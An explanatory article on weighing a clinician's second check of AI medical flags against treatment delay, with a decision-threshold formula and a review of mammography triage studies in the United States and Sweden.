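# When an AI's medical finding needs a second check, and when the check delays treatment

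## What a second check does and how to weigh it against delay

Hospitals and screening programmes run medical images, heart tracings and patient records through software that estimates whether a patient has a given disease. When the estimate passes a set level, the software flags the patient as probably having the disease. In most hospitals, a clinician reviews the finding before anyone acts on the flag. This review is a second check. Clinicians can also check negative findings, and they can do a check before or after treatment begins. A second check spares some healthy people unnecessary treatment, but it takes time, and clinicians occasionally dismiss a disease that the patient has.

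### From a flagged mammogram to treatment

A woman in the United States has a routine mammogram, an X-ray examination of the breasts. Software scores the images as soon as the technologist has taken them, and her score is high enough for a flag. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* (Chung, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes what usually happens next. Radiologists read screening mammograms in batches after the women have gone home, so no clinician reviews the finding until a radiologist reaches her images. If the radiologist also sees something abnormal, the programme calls the woman back on another day for diagnostic imaging (further X-ray views or an ultrasound), which a radiologist also reviews. If those images still look suspicious, she has a biopsy, typically on yet another day, and a pathologist examines the tissue before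 treatment begins.

Patients wait between these reviews. *Timeliness of Breast Diagnostic Imaging and Biopsy in Practice* (Donovan, Kaufman and colleagues, 2023) reports figures from about 400 American breast centres for 2005 to 2019. The typical wait was 7 business days from screening to diagnostic imaging and another 6 from imaging to biopsy. At the slowest tenth of centres, each wait was more than 13 days. Centres submitted their figures voluntarily, so the true waits may well be longer. The longest wait is between diagnosis and surgery. *Longitudinal Increases in Time to Surgery for Patients with Breast Cancer* (Tortorello, Shafique and colleagues, 2024) reports that, among patients whose first treatment was surgery, the median wait rose from 26 days in 2006 to 39 days in 2019.

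The radiologist's reading takes up hardly any of those two months. If the programme dropped the reading of the screening mammogram altogether, the woman would avoid the wait for the batch to be read, but she would still have to wait for a scan, a biopsy and surgery. The downside of a second check is the delay it adds, not the whole two months.

A programme can time the clinician's review in one of three ways. When staff *check first*, they do nothing about the finding until a clinician has confirmed it, as happened with this woman. In a *parallel check*, staff start preparing while the clinician reviews the flag. For example, they might keep her in the building and hold an imaging slot until the radiologist has read the pictures. In a *later check*, staff act on the flag at once, and a clinician reviews it, or a sample of such flags, afterwards. In *autonomous use*, the model's finding decides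 the patient's next step without any clinician's review.

### How often a flag is right

In a primer on medical decisions, McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) wrote that the value of a test lies in detecting people with the disease and excluding people without it. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. When the test gives a continuous score, somebody has to choose the cutoff, and a lower cutoff raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review of breast-screening software, illustrates the size of this trade-off. As the cutoff on one commercial product's scale rose from 3 to 9, the pooled false-positive proportion fell from 72% to 11%, and the false-negative proportion rose from 0.02%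 to 0.12%.

A flagged patient wants to know something else, namely how likely she is to be ill. The figure for that is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the condition. It depends on the prevalence, meaning how common the condition is among the people tested:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

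When the condition is rare, false positives far outnumber true positives. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial model on 22,673 past mammograms from a Swiss screening programme, 130 of them from women with cancer. With the same cutoff for all machines, sensitivity was 83.8% and specificity 81.8%. The model therefore flagged 109 of the 130 cancers and roughly 4,100 of the 22,543 mammograms without cancer. These figures give a PPV of about 2.6%, or one cancer in every 39 flags.

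Comparing such percentages requires checking their denominators. Breast radiologists often quote a PPV for a later stage than the raw flag, and Chung and colleagues give three: cancers per woman recalled, per biopsy recommended and per biopsy performed. Each counts only women whom a radiologist has already judged to need more attention, so none is the PPV of a raw flag.

### The threshold approach

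Clinicians may treat a disease that can kill quickly even when it is not very probable. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives malaria as an example and contrasts it with a suspicious spot on the lung, where clinicians want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy.

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) expresses this intuition as a formula. In the notation of *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. If no further test is available, treatment does more good than harm once the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%.

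A test splits that single threshold in two. Below the *testing threshold*, the doctor should withhold treatment without testing. Above the *test-treatment threshold*, the doctor should treat without testing, because even a negative result would leave the disease likely enough to treat, and a doctor who followed that result would do more harm than good. The test is worth doing only between the two thresholds.

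*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews attempts to quantify these thresholds for tuberculosis. One study it covers inferred them from clinicians' choices in hypothetical cases of patients with HIV who could be given a rapid molecular test. For a stable patient in hospital with possible tuberculosis of the lungs, the test-treatment threshold was 97%, so nearly every such patient should have the test before treatment. For an unstable patient it was 23%. The disease and the test were the same in both cases, and the threshold fell by more than 70 percentage points only because leaving a sick patient untreated is far more dangerous when the patient is unstable.

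### A break-even probability for the second check

A clinician's review of a flag works like a test that stands between the finding and the treatment. Pauker and Kassirer's method has room for the risks of the test itself, but reading a picture does no physical harm to anyone. Its cost is time, and the time mainly hurts patients who are ill. The simplified version that follows is this text's own, and it gives the delay a separate term. It needs six quantities:

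- *p*, the chance that a flagged patient is ill
- *H*, the harm of acting on a false alarm (a flag on a patient who does not have the condition)
- *s*, the share of false alarms that the check stops
- *D*, the harm that the delay does to an ill patient
- *m*, the share of ill patients whom the check wrongly dismisses
- *L*, the harm of such a dismissal

All harms are in the same unit. It does not matter which unit, because only the ratios count.

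Suppose staff act on every flag at once. Ill patients get treatment without delay, and the expected harm per flagged patient comes from false alarms alone: (1 − p)H. Now suppose a clinician checks first. A share 1 − s of the false alarms still gets through, at a cost of (1 − p)(1 − s)H. The ill patients whom the clinician confirms suffer the delay, which adds p(1 − m)D, and those whom the clinician dismisses add pmL. Subtracting one total from the other shows that checking first is better when

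(1 − p)sH > p[(1 − m)D + mL]

The left side is the harm that the check prevents, and the right side is the harm that it causes. They balance at the break-even probability:

break-even p = sH / (sH + (1 − m)D + mL)

If a flagged patient's chance of disease is below this threshold, a clinician should check first. If it is above the threshold, acting at once does less expected harm, and the patient is an *obvious case*. When the delay does no harm (D = 0), the expression becomes de Rooij and colleagues' test-treatment threshold, where s is the test's specificity, m is the share of ill patients it misses, and L is the benefit those patients forgo.

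The values in this table are inventions, there only to show how the formula behaves.

| Situation | H | s | D | m | L | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment follows the flag, slow disease | 1 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.84 |
| Treatment follows the flag, urgent disease | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.58 |
| Only another scan follows the flag, slow disease | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.35 |

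If 50 of 100 patients flagged for the slow disease are ill, a second check stops 40 of the 50 false alarms and so prevents 40 units of harm. It causes about 7 units by delaying or dismissing patients who are ill, so checking first is much better. If 90 of the 100 are ill, the check prevents only 8 units and causes about 13. The break-even point is the probability of illness above which it is better to act without a check. It falls to 0.58 if delay is ten times as harmful. If the next step is instead a tenth as harmful, because it is only another scan, the break-even point falls to 0.35. For a patient with an even chance of having the slow disease, it is therefore better to order another scan without a second check, but to check before starting treatment.

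In the first row, wrongful dismissals do more harm than the delay, since mL is 0.1 and (1 − m)D is about 0.05. A faster check would reduce only the harm from delay, and even an instantaneous one would leave the break-even at 0.89.

Suppose the clinician in a parallel check finishes before the preparations do, so ill patients lose no time, and suppose that unnecessary preparation does 0.05 units of harm to a patient whom the clinician then sends home. With the other figures from the urgent disease, a parallel check does the least harm of the three options when p is between about 0.08 and 0.88. Checking first does less harm below that range, and acting at once does less harm above it. So when delay does a lot of harm and preparation does little, a parallel check does the least harm for most values of p.

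Real values are harder to find. In *Quantifying the impact of treatment delays on breast cancer survival outcomes*, Ungvari, Fekete and colleagues (2025) pooled 20 cohorts and found that a four-week delay in treatment was associated with a 12% higher hazard of death from any cause. Scaled proportionally, that is about 3% for a week and less than 0.5% for a day. Results varied widely between cohorts. One with 420,792 patients showed no effect, while another with 147,682 showed a 59% increase. All of this evidence is observational, and patients who wait longer differ in other ways that affect survival. Tortorello and colleagues, for instance, found that long waits for surgery were more common among patients with other illnesses and among the uninsured.

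The share of false alarms that the check stops depends on what the false alarms look like. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second radiologist corrected 63% of the software's errors on large benign calcium deposits but only 21% of its errors on benign masses. If the other numbers for the slow disease stayed the same, the break-even would be 0.81 for the calcium deposits and 0.59 for the masses, because a check that stops a smaller share of false alarms justifies less delay.

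### What the formula leaves out

The sum covers one patient at a time. A radiologist who stops other work to read one flag leaves other mammograms unread, and D includes neither the radiologist's time nor the harm to those other women. Acting on flags at once can also harm other patients, because false alarms then fill the scanning slots that ill patients need. The number of flags can be large. The literature review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a British regional programme in which the vendor's preset cutoff produced a recall rate of 48.3%. Local adjustment cut this to 13.0%, but a software upgrade on the mammography equipment then roughly tripled it.

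The formula also assumes that p is known. In practice p comes from a score, and staff can read the score as a probability only if the model is well calibrated. In a well-calibrated model, predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 30% of patients with a score of 30% turn out to be ill. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that a decision at one cutoff requires only that patients' actual chance of disease fall on the same side of the cutoff as their score.

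Even that weaker condition can fail for some groups of patients. A score that fits the prevalence in the training data becomes inaccurate when the prevalence changes. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) shows that if prevalence changes by different amounts in different groups, the size of the error also differs between them. Its experiments used general population data and no medical images, but the error follows arithmetically from the change in prevalence. If a disease is rarer in a group than it was in training, that group's scores run too high, and some false alarms will look like obvious cases. If the disease is more common, the scores run too low, and ill patients wait for a check that they would have been better off without.

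A second reader reduces error only if it errs on different cases from the first, as Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) argue about language models in diagnosis in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*. In their invented audit of 1,000 cases, the clinician errs in 9.5% and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but in the audit both are wrong in 1.5%. The clinician is therefore wrong in a fifth of the cases that the model gets wrong, about twice the clinician's usual rate. A hospital that estimated s from its radiologists' overall accuracy would overestimate the check's benefit. It has to measure s on the model's own false alarms.

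In mammography, software and radiologists seem to miss some of the same cancers, but the overlap is only partial. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, tested two models on cancers from an Australian programme. The models were somewhat less sensitive to cancers that two radiologists had missed at an earlier screening (83% and 80%) than to the other screen-detected cancers (90% and 87%). But *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* looked at 26 cancers on which software and humans had disagreed, and found that the ones the software missed were much smaller (a median of 9 mm) than the ones humans missed (21 mm). The overlap can also grow in use through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent scrutiny.

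How much the harms count is a matter of judgement. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease, so two patients with the same p can reasonably end up on different sides of the threshold. They also warn against counting one harm twice, in both the probability and the outcome, which happens easily when doctors define the disease by the event that treatment should prevent, such as a recurrent blood clot.

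Clinicians do not weigh harms according to the formula. In the tuberculosis studies, most of them said they would not treat below a probability somewhere between 20% and 50%, while the calculated thresholds were around 2% to 3%. De Rooij and colleagues suggest one explanation, that doctors count a death from an unjustified treatment as worse than a death from the untreated disease. Whoever sets H for a hospital will have to decide whether to do the same.

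### Why a high score does not make a case obvious

Skipping the check for the highest scores is hard to justify, because most of them can be false positives. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, applied two models to about 130,000 past mammograms from the Norwegian screening programme. If the top 5% of scores count as positive, slightly under 90% of the positive mammograms do not show cancer, so p is only a little above 0.1 for a woman in that group.

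Radiologists can easily recognise many of these high-scoring false alarms. Martiniussen and colleagues drew a sample of 120 mammograms that both models had placed in the top 5%, from women with no cancer diagnosis over up to six years of follow-up. Two radiologists judged 76% of them normal. The share was 93% when they could compare the woman's earlier mammograms and 58% when they could not. These figures overstate how well the check works, because the reviewers knew that none of the women had cancer and the original readers had already passed every one of these mammograms. But the reviewers had the same foreknowledge in both groups, so the gap between 93% and 58% still shows that earlier mammograms help a good deal. The model that Blum and colleagues tested cannot use them.

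A given score also doesn't mean the same thing on every machine. In the Swiss data, the same software gave cancers found at screening a median score of 75 on Siemens machines, 74 on GE machines and 28 on Philips machines. A rule that sent every woman with a score above 70 straight to further tests would have left out at least three-quarters of the cancers found on the Philips machines.

The break-even depends on how harmful the next step is and how much harm waiting does, and even a perfectly calibrated score measures neither. In the invented example where only another scan follows the flag, the break-even was 0.35. The Norwegian figure of roughly one in ten is below that, so a radiologist should still look first. With the other numbers unchanged, a one-in-ten chance would count as an obvious case only if a needless scan did no more than about a fiftieth of the harm of a needless treatment.

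## Breast screening in the United States: same-day follow-up of flagged mammograms

In the United States, a woman has usually gone home by the time a radiologist reads her screening mammogram, so an abnormal reading means a recall for diagnostic imaging on another day. More than 3.8 million people get such a recall, according to *AI triage flags half of screen-detected cancers in top 2% of scans*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Most of them don't have cancer. In *Risk-Stratified Screening*, Lin, Hoyt and colleagues (2025) report an average of 20 days between screening and diagnostic imaging in their own health system, the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA).

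Some health systems read the mammogram while the woman waits and do any further imaging during the same visit, which avoids a delay between screening and follow-up. Few clinics have enough staff and available machines to do this for everyone. A model that flags the mammograms most likely to show cancer lets a clinic offer same-day follow-up to a small group, and a radiologist can still read every flagged mammogram before anyone acts on the flag.

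### The San Francisco study

From December 2024 to June 2025, Chung and colleagues tried same-day follow-up of flagged mammograms at a public hospital in San Francisco where 92% of patients have government insurance or none. Their model, Mirai, is free and open-source and estimates from the mammogram alone how likely a woman is to have breast cancer within a year. Marks (2026) mentions in *How New AI Cuts Breast Cancer Screening Time for High-Risk Women* that Adam Yala, who developed Mirai, is also the study's senior author. The team set the cutoff in advance using 114,229 of the hospital's old mammograms, aiming to flag the highest-risk tenth. In use, Mirai flagged 525 of 4,145 women, or 12.7%.

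On one or two days a week, a research coordinator offered flagged women an immediate reading. The radiologists knew that Mirai had flagged these women, but they saw neither the score nor any marks on the images. If the reading was abnormal, the woman could have diagnostic imaging the same day, provided a machine was free. This is close to a parallel check, with the woman staying in the building as the only preparation. On all other days the model ran but no one was told its results, and the 410 women it flagged went through the usual pathway and formed the comparison group.

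Mirai flagged 115 women on days when the coordinator was working, and 100 of them consented. Radiologists read 94 of their mammograms immediately. They asked for more imaging for 31 women, and 26 had it the same day. Thirteen women then had a biopsy, and six had cancer.

| Median time from screening mammogram to | Flagged, immediate reading | Flagged, usual pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 13 minutes (94 women) | 192 minutes (410 women) |
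| End of diagnostic imaging | 1.3 hours (30 women) | 853 hours (79 women) |
| Biopsy | 20 days (13 women) | 59 days (37 women) |

The radiologists' check spared 69 of the 100 women further imaging. The clinic screens about 31 women a day, so Mirai would flag about four, and the radiologists would send about one of those for imaging. Without the check, all four would need same-day work-ups, and the clinic normally fits in no more than two a day. Over the whole study, screening found cancer in 17 of the 525 flagged women (3%). That rate is far below the break-even probability in the earlier invented example where only a scan follows the flag.

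Nobody knows how many cancers the radiologists wrongly dismissed, because the team followed some women for only three months. The model failed to flag 8 of the 25 screen-detected cancers, so those eight women had no chance of a quick reading.

### Reading time and waiting time

In the comparison group, the result took about 3 of the 853 hours, so almost all of the delay came after the radiologist had finished. The subtraction is only approximate, because all 410 women got a result but only 79 completed diagnostic imaging. Chung and colleagues also give both averages for the ten women in the comparison group who had screen-detected cancers. Their results took 24 hours on average, and their imaging ended at 1,375 hours on average. Both averages cover the same women, so the subtraction is exact, and 98% of their wait came after the reading.

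For most of the three hours in the usual pathway, the mammogram waits in a list. In the quick group, alerting the coordinator, reaching a radiologist, reading the images and telling the woman took 13 minutes in total. The wait is much longer at some clinics. Radiology Business described an outpatient site where the average turnaround fell from 9.6 days to 3.9 days after the site introduced AI triage, although a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

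The San Francisco hospital kept the radiologist's reading and still eliminated nearly all of the five-week wait for women whose mammograms were flagged. Dropping the reading and changing nothing else would have saved about three hours. Those three hours matter because the woman goes home during them, and the clinic then has to reach her, find an appointment and get her to come back, whereas a 13-minute reading is finished before she leaves.

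The time saved was also limited to the imaging. The team did not reserve biopsy slots, and only two women had a biopsy on the day of their mammogram. Going by the medians, the wait between imaging and biopsy barely differed, at about 23 days in the comparison group and 20 days in the quick group. Marks correctly reports that for women with cancer the average wait for a biopsy fell from over two months to under 10 days, but the under-10-day figure comes from six women.

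### How far to trust the comparison

Chung and colleagues did not randomise. The coordinator's availability decided which days were quick days, and the women on those days were similar in age and breast density to the women on other days. Consent is a bigger problem, because the quick group contains only women the coordinator could reach and who agreed to stay, while the comparison group contains every flagged woman, including those who would have said no.

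Radiologists also recalled more women in the quick group, 31% compared with 21.5% in the comparison group. Chung and colleagues suggest that radiologists ask for more images when they know that a woman is at high risk and still in the building. Some of the extra recalls may have been needless. But the quick group also had more cancer, at 60 per 1,000 women compared with 24, though this difference could be due to chance. If the quick group had more suspicious images, its biopsies might have come sooner anyway. The biopsy figures are therefore weaker evidence than the imaging figures, because these differences are far too small to explain the gap between 1.3 and 853 hours.

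Same-day follow-up saves more time at clinics where patients had been waiting longer. In national figures from Donovan and colleagues, the typical wait for diagnostic imaging was 7 business days. A clinic with that wait would save its patients about a week, compared with five weeks in San Francisco.

### A randomised trial in Chicago

*Triaging mammography with artificial intelligence* (Friedewald, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a Google model at Northwestern University. The trial enrolled 1,000 women between March 2021 and May 2022 and analysed 855. In the experimental group, the study coordinator learned by email which women the model had flagged, and a radiologist, if available, read their mammograms within 30 minutes. Women who needed more imaging could have it during the same visit.

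In the control group, patients waited an average of 25.6 days for further imaging and 55.9 days for a biopsy diagnosis. In the experimental group, imaging came 6.4 days sooner and the biopsy diagnosis 16.8 days sooner. The 6.4-day estimate is quite uncertain, since its confidence interval extends down to 0.3 days.

These time savings look small next to San Francisco's, mainly because they are averages over everyone in the experimental group who needed more imaging, whether or not the model had flagged them. Radiologists recalled 79 women in that group, of whom the model had flagged only 33. Chung and colleagues, who compare their results with this trial, report that 24 women had same-day imaging. If 24 of 79 women skip a wait of 25.6 days and the other 55 wait as before, the average wait falls by about 8 days, close to what the trial found.

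The software selected which women's mammograms to read first. To separate the effect of that selection from the benefit of quick reading, Friedewald and colleagues simulated a clinic that picks the same share of women at random. The software selected 130% more of the women who needed a biopsy than random picking did, and 45% more of those who needed extra imaging, though the interval for the second figure starts at zero. It flagged all six cancers that the screening pathway found in the two groups, but with so few cases, its true sensitivity could be as low as 54%.

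The model flagged 28% of the experimental group, nearly twice the 14.4% its cutoff was expected to flag based on the hospital's old mammograms. As in San Francisco, radiologists read the flagged mammograms and saw no need for further imaging in most cases (98 of 131 women).

One case in the control group shows the other kind of error. A radiologist read a 72-year-old woman's mammogram as normal, but an MRI scan, done because of her dense breasts, then found an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. When the researchers ran the model on her mammogram, it flagged her. The radiologist never saw that flag, but even a radiologist who had seen it might well have read the mammogram the same way, because flags in this trial came without any explanation or location on the image.

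### How few mammograms need a quick reading

A clinic that cannot interrupt its radiologists for 28% of mammograms could set a much higher cutoff. In *Artificial Intelligence Could Help Prioritize Mammograms for Faster Follow-Up*, Miglioretti (2026) describes a study in which she and her colleagues applied two commercial products, both cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), to 3,468 consecutive mammograms from late 2022. Screening had found 20 cancers among them. For both products, the highest-scoring 2% of mammograms contained half of these cancers, and the highest-scoring 10% contained between 75% and 90%.

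The AI flagged two per cent of the 3,468 mammograms, or about 69 in eleven weeks, which is a little over one per working day. A radiologist could read that many immediately with hardly any disruption. About one in seven of the flagged mammograms showed a cancer that screening had found. That is a high proportion for flags that no one had yet checked, but it still means that most of these women did not need a biopsy.

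Reading the top 2% of mammograms right away would spare few recalled women a second trip, because that group contained only 7.5% to 9% of recalls. AuntMinnie reports an AUC above 0.9 for screen-detected cancers and below 0.7 for recalls. AUC measures how well a score separates two groups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Miglioretti points out that these products are designed to find cancer, whereas radiologists also recall women for benign findings that look suspicious. A clinic that mainly wants to spare women a second trip would need to read many more mammograms right away than one that mainly wants to find cancers sooner.

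The study was retrospective, so nobody got a faster result. "Half of the cancers" was only ten cancers, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about 27% and 73%.

### Who waits longer instead

Reading one woman's mammogram sooner delays the others. Suppose six mammograms are waiting, each takes five minutes to read, and only the last is flagged. In order of arrival, the radiologist starts on it after 25 minutes. If the radiologist reads it first, that woman waits 25 minutes less and the other five each wait five minutes more, so the total wait is the same. Now suppose the last three mammograms are all flagged, but only one of those women has cancer. If the radiologist reads those three first, each of those women waits 15 minutes less and each of the other three waits 15 minutes more. The woman with cancer gains 15 minutes instead of 25 because two mammograms with false alarms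 were also moved forward.

*Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) uses queueing theory to show that triage software saves more time in a busy, short-staffed department. Flagged patients save time by moving ahead of others in the queue, but a longer queue also contains more people to push back. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) criticises earlier work for counting the time saved for patients with the target disease while neglecting the delay to patients with other urgent conditions.

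Reading flagged screening mammograms first does almost no harm to the other women, because they have already gone home and a result five minutes later makes no difference to them. In San Francisco, the median time to a result for women outside the scheme was 166 minutes on quick days and 153 minutes on other days, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These women also waited no longer for imaging or biopsy.

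A same-day ultrasound takes about half an hour that the clinic had not planned for, so women with later appointments have to wait or lose their slot. Lin, Hoyt and colleagues (2024) simulated 500 days at a UCLA breast clinic with three mammography machines and two ultrasound machines in *Using Discrete Event Simulation to Design and Assess an AI-aided Workflow*. In the simulation, same-day work-up reduced the clinic's capacity by 4%, from 47.7 to 45.8 patients a day, and made waits before most examinations 13% to 31% longer.

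The percentages overstate the disruption. The longest added wait was three minutes (0.05 hours), and some of the lost appointments would be offset because a woman who has her diagnostic imaging the same day frees a later slot, which the simulation didn't count. Staying open half an hour longer brought the daily number back up to 48.5. Adding a third ultrasound machine did nearly as well and also shortened the waits for ultrasound, which longer opening hours did not.

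But the simulation's assumptions about radiologists are too optimistic. Simulated radiologists are never the bottleneck and agree with 70% to 90% of flags. In the real studies, radiologists agreed with only about 31% in San Francisco and 25% in Chicago. In the simulation's worst tested case, radiologists spent 28 minutes a day on flags they rejected. With Chicago's rates and the simulation's 12 minutes per reading, a clinic that screens 24 women a day would have about five rejected flags, which would take an hour of a radiologist's time.

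Some days also bring far more recalls than the average. In the UCLA group's simulations, the number of recalled women varied from 0 to 14 a day, and a clinic cannot do 14 unplanned work-ups in one day. Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a schedule that spreads high-risk women evenly over the week and screens them in the morning, to leave time for more imaging. Under their most favourable assumptions, the number of days with more than twice the usual recalls fell from 98 to 24 a year. Average waits rose by 2.4 minutes, and low-risk women could no longer book a morning appointment.

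### Whether a few weeks matter

Most research on delay in breast cancer measures the delay from diagnosis. Ungvari and colleagues estimated a 12% higher hazard of death for a four-week delay and a 39% higher hazard for a twelve-week delay, with large differences between studies. *Prolonged time to breast cancer surgery and the risk of metastasis* cites an earlier meta-analysis that estimated an 8% increase in 15-year mortality for every four weeks of delay. A review of this literature, *Delays in Initiating Anti-Cancer Therapy for Early-Stage Breast Cancer*, concludes that convincing answers are still lacking.

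Same-day imaging shortens an earlier wait, between an abnormal mammogram and the diagnosis, and there is less evidence about the effects of that wait. In Canadian data summarised in *Clinical and prognostic factors associated with diagnostic wait times*, women who waited more than 20 weeks had larger tumours and more spread to the lymph nodes than women who waited 4 to 12 weeks. Flagged women in San Francisco's usual pathway had their biopsies after a median of about 8 weeks, so the Canadian comparison shows little about how much they would gain from a biopsy at 3 weeks.

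*Mammography facilities serving vulnerable women have longer follow‐up times* covers eight facilities in San Francisco from 2005 to 2012. At the four with slow follow-up, 20% of cancers were at stage IIb or later, compared with 14% at the four with fast follow-up. The difference remained after adjustment for age, family history, ethnicity and time since the previous mammogram. But patients at the slow facilities may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure, and some cancers may already have been advanced at the time of the mammogram. By contrast, a Norwegian study, *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis in women*, found no significant difference in survival between missed cancers and those diagnosed without delay.

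A rough estimate of the benefit rests on three assumptions: one in ten women with a screen-detected cancer would die of it within 15 years, each four weeks of delay raises mortality by 8%, and the 39 days San Francisco saved before biopsy also bring treatment forward by the same amount. The scheme would then prevent about one death for every 100 women with cancer. It took about 17 quick readings to reach one woman with cancer, so that is about one death prevented per 1,700 quick readings. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and Chung and colleagues did not measure when treatment began.

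Same-day imaging may also mean that fewer women miss follow-up imaging altogether. In the San Francisco comparison group, 9 of the 88 recalled women had no diagnostic imaging during the study, compared with 1 of 31 in the quick group. The difference may be due to chance, but a woman with cancer who never returns for imaging faces a delay of far more than five weeks.

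## Breast screening in Sweden: when one reader replaces two

In the American studies, one radiologist read each mammogram, and most of the delay came after the reading. European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, although many countries are short of breast radiologists. A Swedish trial tested whether software could pick out the mammograms that need only one reader.

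### Double reading and consensus meetings

European guidelines recommend double reading because one radiologist often overlooks a cancer that another sees. In the Norwegian programme, one of the two radiologists had scored the mammogram as negative in 23% of the cancers found at screening, according to *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*. But few of the women screened have cancer, so the gain per reading is small. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is about 2,300 extra readings for each extra cancer.

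In Norway, the two radiologists read independently. In Skåne, the southern Swedish region where the trial took place, the second reader can see the first reader's conclusion. When a finding is difficult, two radiologists review it again in a consensus meeting and decide whether to recall the woman for more imaging. In Britain, a third reader settles disagreements in a step called arbitration.

Consensus meetings prevent many false alarms, but they also miss some cancers. In the Norwegian data, women whose mammograms were dismissed at a consensus meeting had higher odds of a later cancer than women whose mammograms both readers had cleared.

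### The MASAI trial

The trial, called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), ran at four screening sites from April 2021 to December 2022. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, report that 106,106 women came for screening and 172 opted out. The image archive automatically randomised the other 105,934 to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading once their images were ready. The women and the staff taking the images did not know which group each woman was in, but the radiologists did.

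In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The vendor had calibrated the scale so that each score would cover about a tenth of mammograms, but only 7.2% in the trial scored 10. The program also marked suspicious spots on mammograms that scored 8 or higher, and readers were told to look at the images without the marks first.

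A radiologist therefore still read every mammogram, and the trial did not test having the software read alone. Gommers, first author on the final results, made the same point to The ASCO Post in *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*.

The readers saw the software's score before they read the images. Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence them. They hoped that radiologists would recall fewer healthy women if they knew that cancer is rare among low scores, and overlook fewer cancers if they knew that it is common among high scores. But a radiologist who has seen the score no longer checks the software independently. Eye-tracking experiments can test how much such information changes the way people search an image, but MASAI could not. It also cannot separate the effects of the scores, the marks and single reading, because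 it introduced them all together.

Lång and colleagues broke down the cancers by score for the first 80,000 women in the trial, half of whom were in the AI group.

| Risk score | Mammograms | Readers | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |
| Highest 1% (part of score 10) | 490 | 2 | 136 | 3.6 |

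Over the whole trial, radiologists did 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the control group, or 44% fewer with AI. They found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women, a 29% increase. They recalled almost the same number of healthy women in each group (772 and 765) and held almost the same number of consensus meetings (2,023 and 1,958). Nobody timed the readings, but Lång and colleagues assume a rate of 50 mammograms an hour and estimate that the first 80,000 women's mammograms would have taken one radiologist 4.6 months less with AI.

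### The rule for the highest scores

In the trial, readers were to recall women with the highest 1% of scores "except for obvious false positives". Radiologists decided each case, and the exception covered most of the women. Of the 655 with such a score, they recalled 38.9%, or about 255, and sent the other 400 home. An early news report, AuntMinnieEurope's *Swedish group investigates how AI can enhance breast screening*, had described these recalls as automatic with that one exception.

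Among the first 80,000 women, the software picked out 490, of whom at least 28% had cancer. Radiologists thought 301 of these women did not need further tests and recalled the other 189, of whom 136 (72%) had cancer. Hernström and colleagues take this as a reason to leave the final decision to radiologists.

The gain in cancers found was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% over the whole trial. As one explanation, Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the software and trusted it more as they saw the results of their recalls. If they did trust it more, they still recalled about the same share of the women with the highest scores, 38.6% in the first report and 38.9% over the whole trial.

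### Cancers found between screenings

A screening programme can find more cancers without benefiting women if the extra cancers would never have caused illness. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, those found after a normal screening and before the next one. These tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final figures in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*.

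| Result | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Lång and colleagues set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, taking into account how much reading the new method would save. The observed ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The whole interval lies below 1.20, so the trial met its target, though narrowly.

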